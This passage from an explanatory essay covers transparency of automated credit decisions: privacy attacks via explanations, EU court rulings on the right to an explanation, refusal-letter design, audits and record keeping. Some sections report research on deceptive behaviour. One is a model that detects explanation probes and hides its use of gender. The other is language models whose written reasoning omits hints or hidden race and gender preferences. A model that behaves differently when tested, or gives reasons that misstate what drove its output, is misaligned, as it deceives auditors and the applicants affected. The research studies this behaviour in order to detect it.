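Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, tested whether a single counterfactual could reveal that a particular person was in the training data. Training tends to push the line between approval and refusal away from the people in that data. Those people therefore tend to need a bigger change to get a different decision, and an attacker can measure that change.

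Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack reached only 51–52% on census income data. On home-equity credit data, its best result was 64%. When the researchers tuned that version to wrongly flag only 1% of people outside the data, it identified about 5% of the people who were in it.

The best attack also required the person's own data and thousands of records from similar people. An attacker who already has someone's credit file would learn little more than that the person was once a borrower. The same finding would be much more sensitive if the developer had trained the model only on, say, people who had gone bankrupt.

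The privacy risk depends heavily on the type of explanation. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) studied explanations that state how much each input mattered. Attacks using these explanations could reveal who was in the training data for models with hundreds or thousands of inputs, such as shopping histories, but did no better than guessing on two smaller sets of personal data.

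Explanations that show real training records are far riskier. In some cases, Shokri and colleagues could rebuild almost the whole dataset from them. Members of minorities were especially exposed, because unusual records have more influence on a model and appear in explanations more often. The lender therefore shouldn't explain a refusal by showing the applicant a similar past customer.

Publishing the model itself can be even worse, because it can expose the data used to train it. *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (2024) examined random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The researchers rebuilt every training record without error from some of these models, including ones trained on credit-card defaults. However, they mainly tested models trained on data from only 100 people, and the attack worked less well when each tree had learned from a random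 sample of the records, as is common.

Developers can protect training data with differential privacy, which adds randomness so that no single person's record has much effect on the result. A number called ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and a smaller ε means more protection. If the method that produces the explanations meets this standard, Pawelczyk and colleagues show that an attacker's accuracy can't exceed:

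½ + (1 − e^(−ε)) ÷ 2

An attacker can achieve at most about 55% with ε at 0.1, but 82% with ε at 1, which isn't very reassuring. The randomness also makes models less accurate, and may lead to explanations with larger suggested changes than applicants need to make.

Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests*, found that the trade-off between privacy and accuracy can be severe. The only differentially private forests that fully resisted their reconstruction attack predicted no better than a model that gives everyone the same answer. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks through explanations, adds that a defence may not prevent the attack the model's owner is worried about. For example, hiding who was in the training data doesn't stop a rival from copying the model.

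### Applicants who adapt to the rules

If applicants know what raises a score, some will change their behaviour to get a better one. Whether this harms the lender depends on what they change.

Suppose two people each owe $8,000 on a credit card and have a credit score of 612. One pays off the debt, and the other replaces it with a loan from a relative, who doesn't report to credit agencies. Both now score 640 and get a loan from a lender. The first person is now more likely to repay, but the second has only hidden the debt, so the lender is taking a risk that it would have refused before.

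There is good evidence that people misrepresent their circumstances when they know the scoring formula. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) studied the score that Colombia used to decide who was poor enough for welfare. The number of households scoring just inside the limit jumped around the time local officials received the formula. The researchers blamed corrupt officials, and nothing suggests that the families had become poorer.

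The usual reply is that a well-designed system is hard to cheat. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who points out that someone who "games" a credit score by getting out of debt becomes a better borrower. They add that people can't change some inputs, such as their past record. The inputs that are easiest to manipulate are often poor ones, such as a household's water consumption when it is used to detect benefit fraud.

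This reply is convincing for debts and missed payments, but less so for anything an applicant simply states on a form. The lender could check which kind of adaptation it is getting by comparing repayment by people who reapplied successfully after a refusal with repayment by other borrowers who had the same scores. If the reapplicants default more often, some of them probably disguised their position.

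The applicant whose file wrongly records a missed payment was always a better risk than the file suggested, so correcting the error makes the score more accurate. Worries about manipulation are therefore no reason to hide the entry from them.

### Security

A criminal who applies for loans with stolen identities could also use a copy of the lender's model to learn which details trigger a fraud check. Aïvodji and colleagues note that attackers often copy a model first and then search the copy for inputs that fool the original. They can search the copy as often as they like without the lender noticing. This shows how an attack could work, but not how often criminals use explanations this way.

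The lender can reduce the problem by keeping its fraud checks separate from its credit score. It can then withhold the fraud rules and still explain that a missed payment lowered the score. If it combines the two in one model, it may be tempted to keep the whole model secret on security grounds.

Busuioc and colleagues raised a similar concern about the 2022 draft of the EU's AI Act. The draft's confidentiality rules were strictest for policing, asylum and border control, where a wrong decision can do the most harm and the people affected have few other ways to find out what happened.

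### Explanations in place of disclosure

Many organisations offer explanations as a compromise, because an explanation can help people understand a decision without revealing the model. Busuioc and colleagues argue that this compromise mainly protects secrecy.

An organisation can disclose the original material to outsiders, or it can communicate about that material by describing it while keeping it hidden. An explanation is a form of communication. The organisation under scrutiny chooses the method for producing it, and different methods can pick out different factors for the same decision. Many explanations also come from a second, simpler model that only approximates the one used for the decision. Without access to the original material, outsiders can't tell whether the explanation is accurate. Once people accept the explanation as transparency, the organisation no longer seems to need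 a reason for keeping the rest secret.

Technical research supports the claim that explanations can mislead. Aïvodji and colleagues describe earlier work on "fairwashing", in which a dishonest company defends an unfair model by creating simple models that closely match it but look fairer.

Honest explanations can mislead too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a bank that tells a refused applicant about a similar application it would approve. The applicant may reasonably assume that improving those details further would also work, but with a complex model that can be false. Someone told that an income of $45,000 would be enough might earn $47,000 and still be refused.

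The opposing argument is that full disclosure would inform almost nobody. Busuioc and colleagues report several versions of it. Ananny and Crawford argue that people can see inside a system without understanding how it behaves. Kroll and co-authors say that source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for holding a system to account. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht compare finding the relevant facts in a complete disclosure to finding a needle in a haystack.

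Busuioc and colleagues reply that most citizens don't need to read the code, because journalists, researchers and regulators can read it for them and raise the alarm. Their example is COMPAS, a secret US tool for predicting reoffending. Outsiders spent years trying to reconstruct it and still couldn't settle whether it was biased.

The lender's two problems suggest that each side is right about different documents. A short explanation would reveal the false entry, and publishing the two groups' approval rates would reveal the gap between them. The public doesn't need to read the model for either. Someone independent still has to compare the explanations with the model, but an auditor can do that in confidence.

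The argument for full disclosure is stronger when a public authority deploys the system, which is the main concern of Busuioc and colleagues. They want governments to buy only from suppliers that give up secrecy, and to choose models that people can read directly wherever those work equally well.

### What the lender could show to each audience

The table applies these arguments to the lender. It is a suggestion, and the law may require more or less in a particular place.

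| Document | Public | Affected person | Auditor | Regulator or court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Yes. People can't ask about a system they don't know exists. | Yes, before the decision, so that they know a score will count. | Yes, to check that the lender uses the model as intended. | Yes. The purpose determines which laws apply. |
| Input types | Yes, except for fraud checks. Applicants can then check their credit files. | Yes, with the source of each item, so that they know where to send a correction. | Yes, including fraud checks, to look for proxies. | Yes, including fraud checks, to look for unlawful inputs. |
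| Weights | No. A rival could copy the model, and some models reveal training records. | Only the main factors in their own case. The full formula wouldn't reveal a false entry. | Yes, in confidence, to check that explanations match the model. | Yes, on request, to judge whether secrecy is justified. |
| Test results | Totals and methods, which identify nobody. | The same totals. More detail would expose other applicants. | Totals, code and records, except ethnic data that EU law stops the lender sharing. | The same, plus any restricted data the law lets them see, to recalculate disputed figures. |
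| Audit report | A shorter version that lists what the lender removed, to protect secrets without hiding the gaps. | The shorter version. The rest concerns the model and other people. | All of it, so that a later auditor can repeat the tests. | All of it, so that the lender can't hide bad findings. |
| Single decision records | No. They contain people's private finances. | Their own, with the score and cut-off. They are best placed to spot the false entry. | A random sample with names replaced by codes, to compare with payment records. | The disputed record, and others if the claim is about a group. |

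In the United States, a lender that publishes its test results may lose its legal privilege for self-tests. Deciding whether to publish the cut-off of 640 is easier, because the lender would struggle to claim it as a secret once it has appeared in thousands of refusal letters.

The last column matters most when the lender and the applicant disagree about what is secret. In the EU, a court or data-protection authority can examine the material and decide what the applicant should get.

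### Colorado's exception and public registers

Colorado leaves more of this decision to the companies. A deployer that withholds a trade secret must tell the affected person that it has done so. This is better than silence, because the person learns that something is missing and can complain. But the law doesn't require the notice to describe the missing information or explain why it is secret.

The exception also has two gaps. The lender has to notify the applicant only about information the lender withholds, so the applicant may not find out about information the developer never gave the lender. The law also excuses companies from disclosures that would compromise legally required cybersecurity or fraud prevention programmes, and it doesn't require them to give any notice when they rely on this.

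Human reviewers get somewhat more information. They must have enough to understand the main factors behind a score, though not the source code or the weights. A reviewer at the lender should therefore be able to see that a missed payment lowered the applicant's score.

An official register publishes the same basic facts to everyone, before anybody complains. Colorado's law doesn't create one, but the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. Busuioc and colleagues criticised the draft Act because only developers had to register, so the database would miss many actual uses. The final Act also requires public authorities to register the systems they use, but doesn't require this of private companies. The register could therefore list the developer's scoring model without mentioning this lender or its cut-off, and a refused applicant couldn't use it to find out which lenders rely on the model.

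The evidence on existing registers is discouraging. In *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in Dutch central government and found only 5% of them in the national algorithm register, which was voluntary. State auditors have criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own tools. Entries can also be out of date, as Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check was.

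Much less is known about who uses registers. Amsterdam's outdated claims suggest that few people were checking that entry, or that those who noticed the errors couldn't get them changed. But scattered notices are no easier to use. The Cornell students who looked for New York's hiring audits had to search each employer's website separately.

Registers would probably be more complete if affected people could help check them. The lender could print the model's register number in every refusal letter, so that any of the 5,480 people it refuses could look up the entry and report it if it was missing or out of date.

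## Explaining a decision to the person affected

A refused credit applicant can use a register number to look up the scoring model, but they need an explanation of their own refusal to find a missed payment that was wrongly recorded. Two recent judgments about credit scores set out who owes such an explanation in the EU and what it has to contain.

### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR's right to an explanation applies to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. A company that only calculates scores could argue that it decides nothing, because its customer is the one who refuses the applicant. The customer could then say that it doesn't know how the company calculated the score, which would leave the applicant without an explanation.

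The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when agreeing, carrying out or ending a contract. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that SCHUFA's score had a "determining role" because a bad one would inevitably lead to a refusal. The court also took into account that the agency was best placed to explain the score.

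The lender runs its model itself and refuses every applicant who scores below 640, so the lender makes the automated decision and must explain it. If the developer ran the model and sold the scores to the lender, the applicant could demand an explanation from the developer.

The ruling also makes it harder for a lender to avoid the duty by having a loan officer make the final decision. If the officer follows the score almost every time, the lender is probably still drawing strongly on it, but this would be much less clear if the officer overruled the score in a third of cases.

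### The refused phone contract

The second case, the CJEU's *Arrêt de la Cour (première chambre)* (2025), concerned an Austrian mobile operator that refused a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

CK complained to Austria's data-protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company appealed, arguing that because of trade secrecy it didn't have to tell her any more. It had already sent her a score and said it had "aggregated" some social and demographic data about her "in an equivalent manner". In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this wasn't enough for CK to understand how the company had arrived at the score.

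CK had won, but she still got no explanation. The city of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the ruling and decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had sent her nothing new. CK went to court again, and this time Vienna's administrative court had to work out exactly what the company owed her. It appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed at least:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
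- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data earn the same value, as when everyone in one age band gets the same points

The Vienna court had also noticed that the information Dun & Bradstreet gave CK indicated very good creditworthiness, while her real profile apparently implied that she couldn't be trusted to pay €10 a month. Either the company had explained a different score from the one that led to the refusal, or the explanation contained an error.

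The Vienna court referred its questions to the CJEU in 2022. The CJEU paused the proceedings until it had decided the SCHUFA case, and ruled on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK's first victory.

### What the court required

The CJEU ruled that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The court based this on the purpose of the right, because people need to know the reasons for a decision to properly exercise their rights to contest it and put their own view.

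An organisation can't just send a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also can't use the complexity of its calculation as an excuse. CK's expert had listed the formula among the things she needed, but the court cared more about whether she could follow the explanation than whether she could repeat the calculation.

The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which shows how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough for credit scores. The legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) presents such an explanation as mandatory, but the judgment only allows the Vienna court to accept it as sufficient, so a lender could comply in another way. Hirsch (2025), in *Das Bonitätsprüfungsunternehmen muss seinen Algorithmus nicht offenlegen, aber erläutern*, considers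 counterfactuals a good method and suggests that the ruling may also help courts interpret Article 86 of the AI Act.

Under the judgment, the right to check whether personal data are correct is separate from the right to an explanation, and comes from the general right of access to one's own data. The lender's applicant can therefore ask for the data alone and would see the missed payment there. The right of access applies whether software or a loan officer made the decision.

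The CJEU ruled that if Dun & Bradstreet thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't permit such a rule, because the interests have to be weighed in each case.

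The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) is concerned that companies may have to hand over secrets, and hopes that a simple explanation of the process and data will often make this unnecessary. This approach is sensible, but a short, confident letter may also discourage an applicant from asking further questions, whether or not the letter is accurate.

Austria's data-protection authority soon applied the ruling in a letter to the trade body for financial services (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The authority wrote that a general description of how scoring works would probably not be enough, and that the answer must deal with the person's own case. It added that it can fine companies that fail to give the information or to cooperate. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a case in which a credit agency's reply ran to three pages, but the court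 still found phrases such as "providing credit information" too vague to explain why the agency processed the data.

### How to tell whether an explanation is true

CK became suspicious of Dun & Bradstreet's explanation only because it was so favourable. If the company had sent her a mediocre score and a plausible reason, she would have had no cause to doubt them.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court's adviser, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), argued that people must be able to check that the stated method led to the result. To make this possible, the expert in Vienna had proposed that Dun & Bradstreet supply at least 25 real, comparable cases that it had scored at about the same time and by the same rule. Someone could then put the data from each case into the disclosed formula and compare the result with the company's actual score. If the two didn't match, the company couldn't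 be using that formula.

A single case can't provide this check, because many formulas would give the applicant's file a score of 612. One might deduct 43 points for a missed payment, and another the same 43 points for living in a certain postcode. An applicant who sees only their own file and score can't tell which formula was used.

Disclosure would have exposed the finances of 25 strangers to CK. The CJEU's solution is the same as for trade secrets, so the authority or court receives the other people's data and decides what CK may see. The Vienna court had pointed out that if an official checks the data in private, CK has to rely on the official and may lack the details she would need to contest the decision herself.

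The CJEU also dealt with the contradiction between the score Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK and the profile it made for the phone operator. If the company had simply never sent her the profile, she was entitled to see it and to be told why it differed from the score. But the court didn't repeat its adviser's statement that people must be able to verify the logic for themselves. An explanation has to describe what the company really did, and the person who receives it will usually need help to check whether it does.

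### What EU and US law ask for

Article 86 of the EU AI Act and US credit law take different approaches to explaining a decision to the person affected. The date when Article 86 takes effect in practice is disputed. In the US, Regulation B sets the rules for credit refusal notices.

| | GDPR | Article 86 of the AI Act | US credit-refusal notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Fully automated ones, including scores on which another company draws strongly | Those based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person decides | Refusals of credit, with or without AI |
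| Who explains | Whoever makes the automated decision | The deployer | The lender |
| When | On request, normally within a month | On request | Normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application |
| What the person learns | Which of their data counted, and how | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | The specific main reasons, or how to request them |
| What the organisation can leave out | The full algorithm | Probably the full algorithm | How or why each factor lowered the score |

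A US lender that rejects an applicant can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. It has to name the main factors, though the official commentary on Regulation B advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. "Missed payment on a credit account" would be enough, and the lender wouldn't have to state how many points it lowered the score.

That is less than the GDPR demands, but applicants who receive the American notice learn the reasons, or at least that they can ask for them, without having to know the law. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it. The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy and can dispute any errors in it. For someone with a wrong entry in their file, the agency's name may be more useful than a detailed account of the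 model.

EU borrowers also have a newer right to an explanation. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* connects the CJEU's ruling with Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender's check on a borrower involves automated processing, even partly, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the check, including its logic and risks. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so it may add little for ordinary consumer loans.

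### Three letters to one applicant

The lender could explain its refusal in several ways. This letter lists the main factors:

> We refused your application because your credit score of 612 is below our minimum of 640. The factors that lowered your score most were a missed payment, the amount you owe and your recent applications for credit.

A counterfactual explanation would be shorter:

> If your credit file did not record a missed payment, your score would have been 655 and we would have approved your loan.

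The lender could also send a general description of its system:

> We use an automated credit score to decide on loans. It reflects your payment history, your debts, the age of your accounts and your recent credit applications. We approve applicants who score at least 640.

The general description is useless for finding the error. The lender could send the same text to all 10,000 applicants. It would only puzzle someone who has always paid on time.

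The list of factors lets the applicant find the error, because they know they never missed a payment. The lender could easily make the list more helpful by adding the date of the missed payment and the company that reported it, so that the applicant can check it against a bank statement. Without those details, a person who once paid a phone bill late might assume that the letter refers to that and give up.

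The counterfactual letter also reveals the error and shows that it decided the outcome. Removing the entry would add 43 points, 15 more than the applicant needs. With only the list, the applicant might spend weeks correcting their file without knowing whether that would get them the loan.

But the lender's software could have produced a different counterfactual. Suppose the applicant owes $9,000 and the model subtracts 8 points for every $1,000 of debt. If the applicant owed $3,500 less, the score would rise by 28 points to exactly 640. The statement "You would have been approved with debts of $5,500" is as true as the letter about the missed payment, but it doesn't mention the false entry.

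Software that explains a credit refusal may well cite the applicant's current debt rather than a missed payment. Designers often restrict counterfactuals to things that people can change, so that the explanation is useful advice, and nobody can change a past payment. This restriction assumes that the file is correct. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions under the GDPR, wanted them to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result in future. Advice on reducing debt may help an applicant get a better result in future, but it can be of little help in contesting a refusal based on a missed payment that was recorded in error.

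The list, with the date and source of each entry, is therefore the most reliable of the three for finding a mistake. The lender should also include the counterfactual about the missed payment, which takes one more sentence and gives the applicant a reason to act quickly.

### Why two methods can give different reasons

Even a list of factors depends on choices the applicant doesn't see. To calculate how much each factor lowered a score, the lender has to compare the applicant with someone else, and the choice of comparison can change the order of the list.

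Suppose the average applicant owes $8,000 and 20% of applicants have a missed payment on file. The lender could compare our applicant with that average or with a person who has no debts and no missed payments.

| Compared with | Points lost to the missed payment | Points lost to debt |
|---|---|---|
| The average applicant | 34 | 8 |
| Someone with no debts and no missed payments | 43 | 72 |

The missed payment ranks first in one comparison and debt ranks first in the other. Both comparisons are correct and describe the same formula. If the lender used the second comparison and its letter gave only the most important reason, the applicant would not see the false entry for the missed payment.

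This formula just adds up points. With more complex models, explanation methods such as the popular LIME and SHAP also differ because they approximate the model in different ways. LIME creates many slightly altered versions of an application, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP measures how the result changes as the applicant's details replace typical ones, and averages this over different orders of replacement. The two can easily disagree if the model gives debts more weight when an applicant has a short credit history.

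In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six explanation methods to six kinds of model and four real datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed about the same prediction. They also asked data scientists how they handle such conflicts. Many used rules of thumb, such as going with the method they knew best.

If a lender can pick its explanation method after seeing the results, it could explain each refusal with whichever method produces the least embarrassing reasons. A lender should choose its method and its comparison before it sends any letters, record why it chose them, and use them for everyone.

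### Persuasive explanations that are wrong

Readers tend to judge an explanation by whether it sounds right. Anyone with debts will find it believable that debt lowered their credit score, even if the model gave debt no weight. An inaccurate explanation can be especially convincing because its writer can leave out anything awkward or hard to follow.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* how a dishonest company could manipulate the explanations these methods produce. Both methods test a model on invented people, who often look unlike real ones, and the researchers built models that could detect the difference. One, based on German loan data, used gender to judge real applicants but switched to a harmless rule for those it detected as invented, so the explanations tended to point to the harmless rule. The trick worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

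The experiment involved deliberate deception, and nothing suggests that lenders commonly do this. Honest mistakes, which would give the applicant the same polished letter, are probably a bigger problem. A lender might update its model and forget to update the software that writes the letters, or generate letters from a simplified copy that usually, but not always, matches the real model.

### What people do with explanations

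Experiments suggest that people's trust in an explanation is a poor guide to how much they have learned from it. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) asked 127 volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some saw counterfactual explanations, some saw causal explanations, and a control group saw descriptions without an explanation.

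Counterfactuals helped people predict the app's decisions better than the control descriptions, but no better than explanations that named a cause. People nevertheless trusted the counterfactuals more and were more satisfied with them. They also found decisions based on a category easier to understand than those based on an amount. If this also holds for credit decisions, applicants should find "no missed payment" easier to understand than "debts of $5,500".

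People may even trust an explanation with no content. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, gave 30 people a prototype app that recommended meals. One group got real explanations, one got explanations that conveyed no information, and one got none. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but its result is a good reason not to judge explanations by customers' satisfaction.

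Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) studied a situation closer to the lender's in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. Their 267 participants read about a loan application decided by an algorithm. The researchers varied whether the applicant got an explanation, whether a person oversaw the decision and whether the applicant could contest it. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest the decision made them see the procedure as fairer. Neither effect replaced the other, so a lender that explains its decisions well but ignores objections shouldn't expect applicants to find the process fair.

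Participants in these experiments had no money at stake and no false entries to find. A US Federal Trade Commission study of credit files (2012) provides better evidence on whether people can successfully dispute an error. It recruited 1,001 consumers, and an assistant helped each of them review their credit reports.

| Result | Number of people | Share of all 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed at least one possible error | 262 | 26% |
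| Had a report changed after the dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Had a credit score change as a result | 129 | 13% |

Almost four in five participants who disputed something in their file got a change to it. About 5% of all participants moved into a better risk category, which could mean cheaper credit. These results are encouraging for applicants who know what is in their file. But the study had no comparison group, and its participants had expert help, so people who have to manage alone may do worse.

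The lender could run the missing experiment itself. It could send a plain list of factors to a random half of the 5,480 people it refuses, and send the other half a list with the date and source of each entry. It could count how many people in each half get an error corrected. The experiment would cost little, and the lender would learn far more about the letters from it than from surveying people on whether the letters were clear.

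### Reasons written by language models

A lender or employer that uses a large language model to assess applications can ask the model to explain an assessment and get a fluent paragraph within seconds. But that paragraph is more text from the same model and may not match what determined the assessment.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time.

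*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for mismatches without planting hints. The researchers asked models paired questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then whether the second is longer than the first. Some models answered yes to both and gave a reasonable-looking argument each time. The rate of these contradictions ranged from 13% for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The test catches only reasons that lead to contradictory answers. It misses cases where a model answers consistently but leaves out what influenced it, so the low figure doesn't contradict the other study.

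*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on screening job candidates whose names or other details suggested their race and gender. When the prompts included realistic information about the company and told the models to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this, so a rejected candidate who asked for the reasons would have received an explanation about skills and experience.

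Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, and the rates for current ones may be different. But neither the applicant nor the employer can confirm a stated reason by reading it, and that is still true of current models. An employer can test the reason by changing one detail, such as the candidate's name, and running the same application several times. Until it has done so, it shouldn't copy a model's reasons into a rejection letter. Under the CJEU's ruling, an explanation has to describe what the organisation actually did, so a plausible guess wouldn't be enough.

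### How explanations and audits help each other

An auditor, unlike CK, can compare explanations with the model across many cases. Black-box access is enough to test the counterfactual letter. The auditor enters the applicant's file without the missed payment and checks whether the score is 655. To test a list of factors, the auditor must repeat the lender's calculation, which also requires knowing the method and comparison the lender used.

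If 5% of the lender's letters give a wrong reason, an auditor who checks 60 letters at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the wrong ones. The auditor can publish the result without showing applicants anyone else's finances, which avoids the problem with the 25 comparison cases in Vienna.

The refusal letters can also show an auditor where to look for unfair treatment. Suppose the lender gives a short credit history as the main reason in 20% of the letters to group A and 45% of those to group B. The auditor would know to examine that input first and could ask how well it predicts repayment, though the difference wouldn't prove discrimination.

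Complaints can reveal data errors that a random sample of files can easily miss. Suppose 25 people respond to the lender's letters by saying they never missed a payment, and 18 of them name the same phone company. The auditor can then check that company's records, and may find other customers with the same false entry who never noticed it. This works only if the lender logs complaints in a form that an auditor can search.

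In Austria, people have begun to pool their data on a large scale, although Edwards and Veale doubted that individuals would manage to act together in this way. *Over 40,000 CRIF queries*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, describes how the group collected the answers people received from the credit agency CRIF and asked them to look for mistakes in their data. noyb also planned to work with a professor of financial mathematics to compare more than 28,000 scores with people's real finances. Because participants choose to share their own files, noyb avoids the conflict over strangers' data that held up CK's case.

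noyb suggested before the analysis was finished that CRIF's scores had little to do with people's actual finances. It campaigns against such companies, so the finished comparison will be better evidence than that early impression. Its volunteers may also differ from other people, since someone who has just been refused credit has more reason to join. The lender's complaints have the same bias. They can lead an auditor to a false entry, but only a random sample of files can show how common false entries are.

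## Reconstructing and reviewing a disputed decision

An applicant who learns that a missed payment was recorded in error will ask the lender to reconsider. The lender then has to work out how it reached the refusal, which may be months old and may have come from a model version it no longer uses.

### From the complaint to a new decision

Suppose the lender refused the applicant in March and the complaint arrives in September. The lender begins by retrieving the application, credit file, model version and cut-off it used in March, along with a record of anything its staff did. It needs the original credit file rather than a new one, because the agency may have added or removed entries since then.

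The lender then runs the March version on the March file without changing anything. If the score is 612, the lender very probably has the right version and the right data. If it is 618, something is missing from the reconstruction, such as an unrecorded update or a figure edited by a loan officer. The lender should find the cause before going on, because otherwise it can't tell whether a later change in the score comes from the correction or from the discrepancy.

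Next, the lender checks the missed payment with the company that reported it, removes the entry and runs the March version again. Nothing else has changed, so removing the false entry accounts for the entire rise from 612 to 655.

Finally, the lender decides afresh. A score of 655 is above the cut-off of 640, so the lender should have approved the loan in March. But if the applicant has borrowed another $2,000 by September, the model deducts 16 points and the score falls to 639. A lender that looked only at the current position would refuse someone it should have approved six months earlier. The applicant may have taken on that debt because of the refusal. It would be fairer to use the March score unless something serious has changed, such as the loss of a job.

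Each step depends on particular records:

| Step | Records needed | What nobody can establish without them |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the inputs | The application and credit file exactly as the lender received them | Whether the false entry was in the file in March |
| Find the model version | The version number and a copy that still runs, with the code that prepares the data | Whether the model really gives this file 612 |
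| Find the cut-off | A dated list of cut-offs and permitted exceptions | Whether 612 was too low on that day |
| Find the human actions | Who saw the score, when, what else they looked at and what they decided | Whether a person or the software made the decision |
| Correct the entry | The original payment record and the applicant's evidence | Whether the entry is false |
| Score again | The corrected file and the new score | Whether the entry changed the result |
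| Decide afresh | The reviewer's name, evidence and reasons | Whether anyone really reconsidered |

Some systems, such as large language models, may give different answers to the same application. A lender that used one would have to rely on the output it saved in March, and could estimate the effect of the correction only by running the original and corrected files many times.

Correcting the lender's copy of the file is also not enough. If the credit agency keeps the false entry, the next file the lender orders will contain it. In the United States, the applicant can dispute the entry with the agency, which normally has 30 days to investigate. Colorado's attorney general proposed an easier standard for the lender's copy in August 2026. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the applicant's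 word would be enough to correct it if the lender got the data from someone else and had no documents to support it.

The October draft of the same rules would have helped the applicant trace the error. It would have required a lender that doesn't control the disputed data to list, within 15 days, every third party that does. Crenshaw objected that companies can't track data across all their suppliers that quickly, and wanted them to name only the direct supplier. The deadline may well be too short, but the longer list would be more useful to this applicant, because the direct supplier is the credit agency, which only repeats what another company reported.

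### The version problem

An audit covers a system as it was when the auditor examined it. An explanation has to describe the version that made the decision, since the CJEU requires companies to explain the procedure they actually applied. If the developer updates the model between the audit and the decision, the audit and the explanation can contradict each other even though both are correct.

Suppose the developer finds in June that a single missed payment predicts default less well than it had thought. It updates the model to deduct 10 points instead of 43 for a missed payment. An auditor examines the new version in August and reports that one missed payment rarely decides an application. The applicant's letter, which describes the March version, states that a missed payment decided their application. Both documents are correct, but a journalist who compared them would reasonably suspect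 that one was false.

The update can also cause a review to miss the error. The uncorrected file scores 645 on the new version, so a lender that simply reran the application in September would approve it, close the complaint and never discover the false entry. That entry could then lead another lender to refuse the applicant a loan.

The lender also cannot use the August audit to defend its March decisions. If the auditor found equal error rates for groups A and B, that result would apply only to the new version. The old version might have had a large gap between the groups that the update closed.

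Colorado's law deals with part of this by requiring developers to notify deployers of a "material update", meaning a change likely to affect the system's outputs, performance or intended use in a way that matters. Bug fixes without such an effect are exempt. But the developer only has to give notice "within a reasonable time", so the lender could use a new version for a while without knowing. If the lender controls the cut-off or the software that writes the refusal letters, the developer won't report changes to them, so the lender has to log those changes itself.

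A version number and date on every decision, letter and audit report would let readers see which documents belong together. After a material update, the lender could also run the old and new versions on the same past applications to see which decisions change and whether the last audit's main findings still hold.

### How long to keep the records

The lender needs old records to review a decision, so laws on AI set minimum periods for keeping them. The records also contain details of people's private finances, and the GDPR limits how long an organisation can keep personal data.

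The EU's AI Act will require developers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Banks keep theirs under the record-keeping rules for financial services. Colorado requires deployers to keep compliance records for at least three years after each decision. The GDPR sets no fixed period, but an organisation may keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose, which can include defending against a legal claim.

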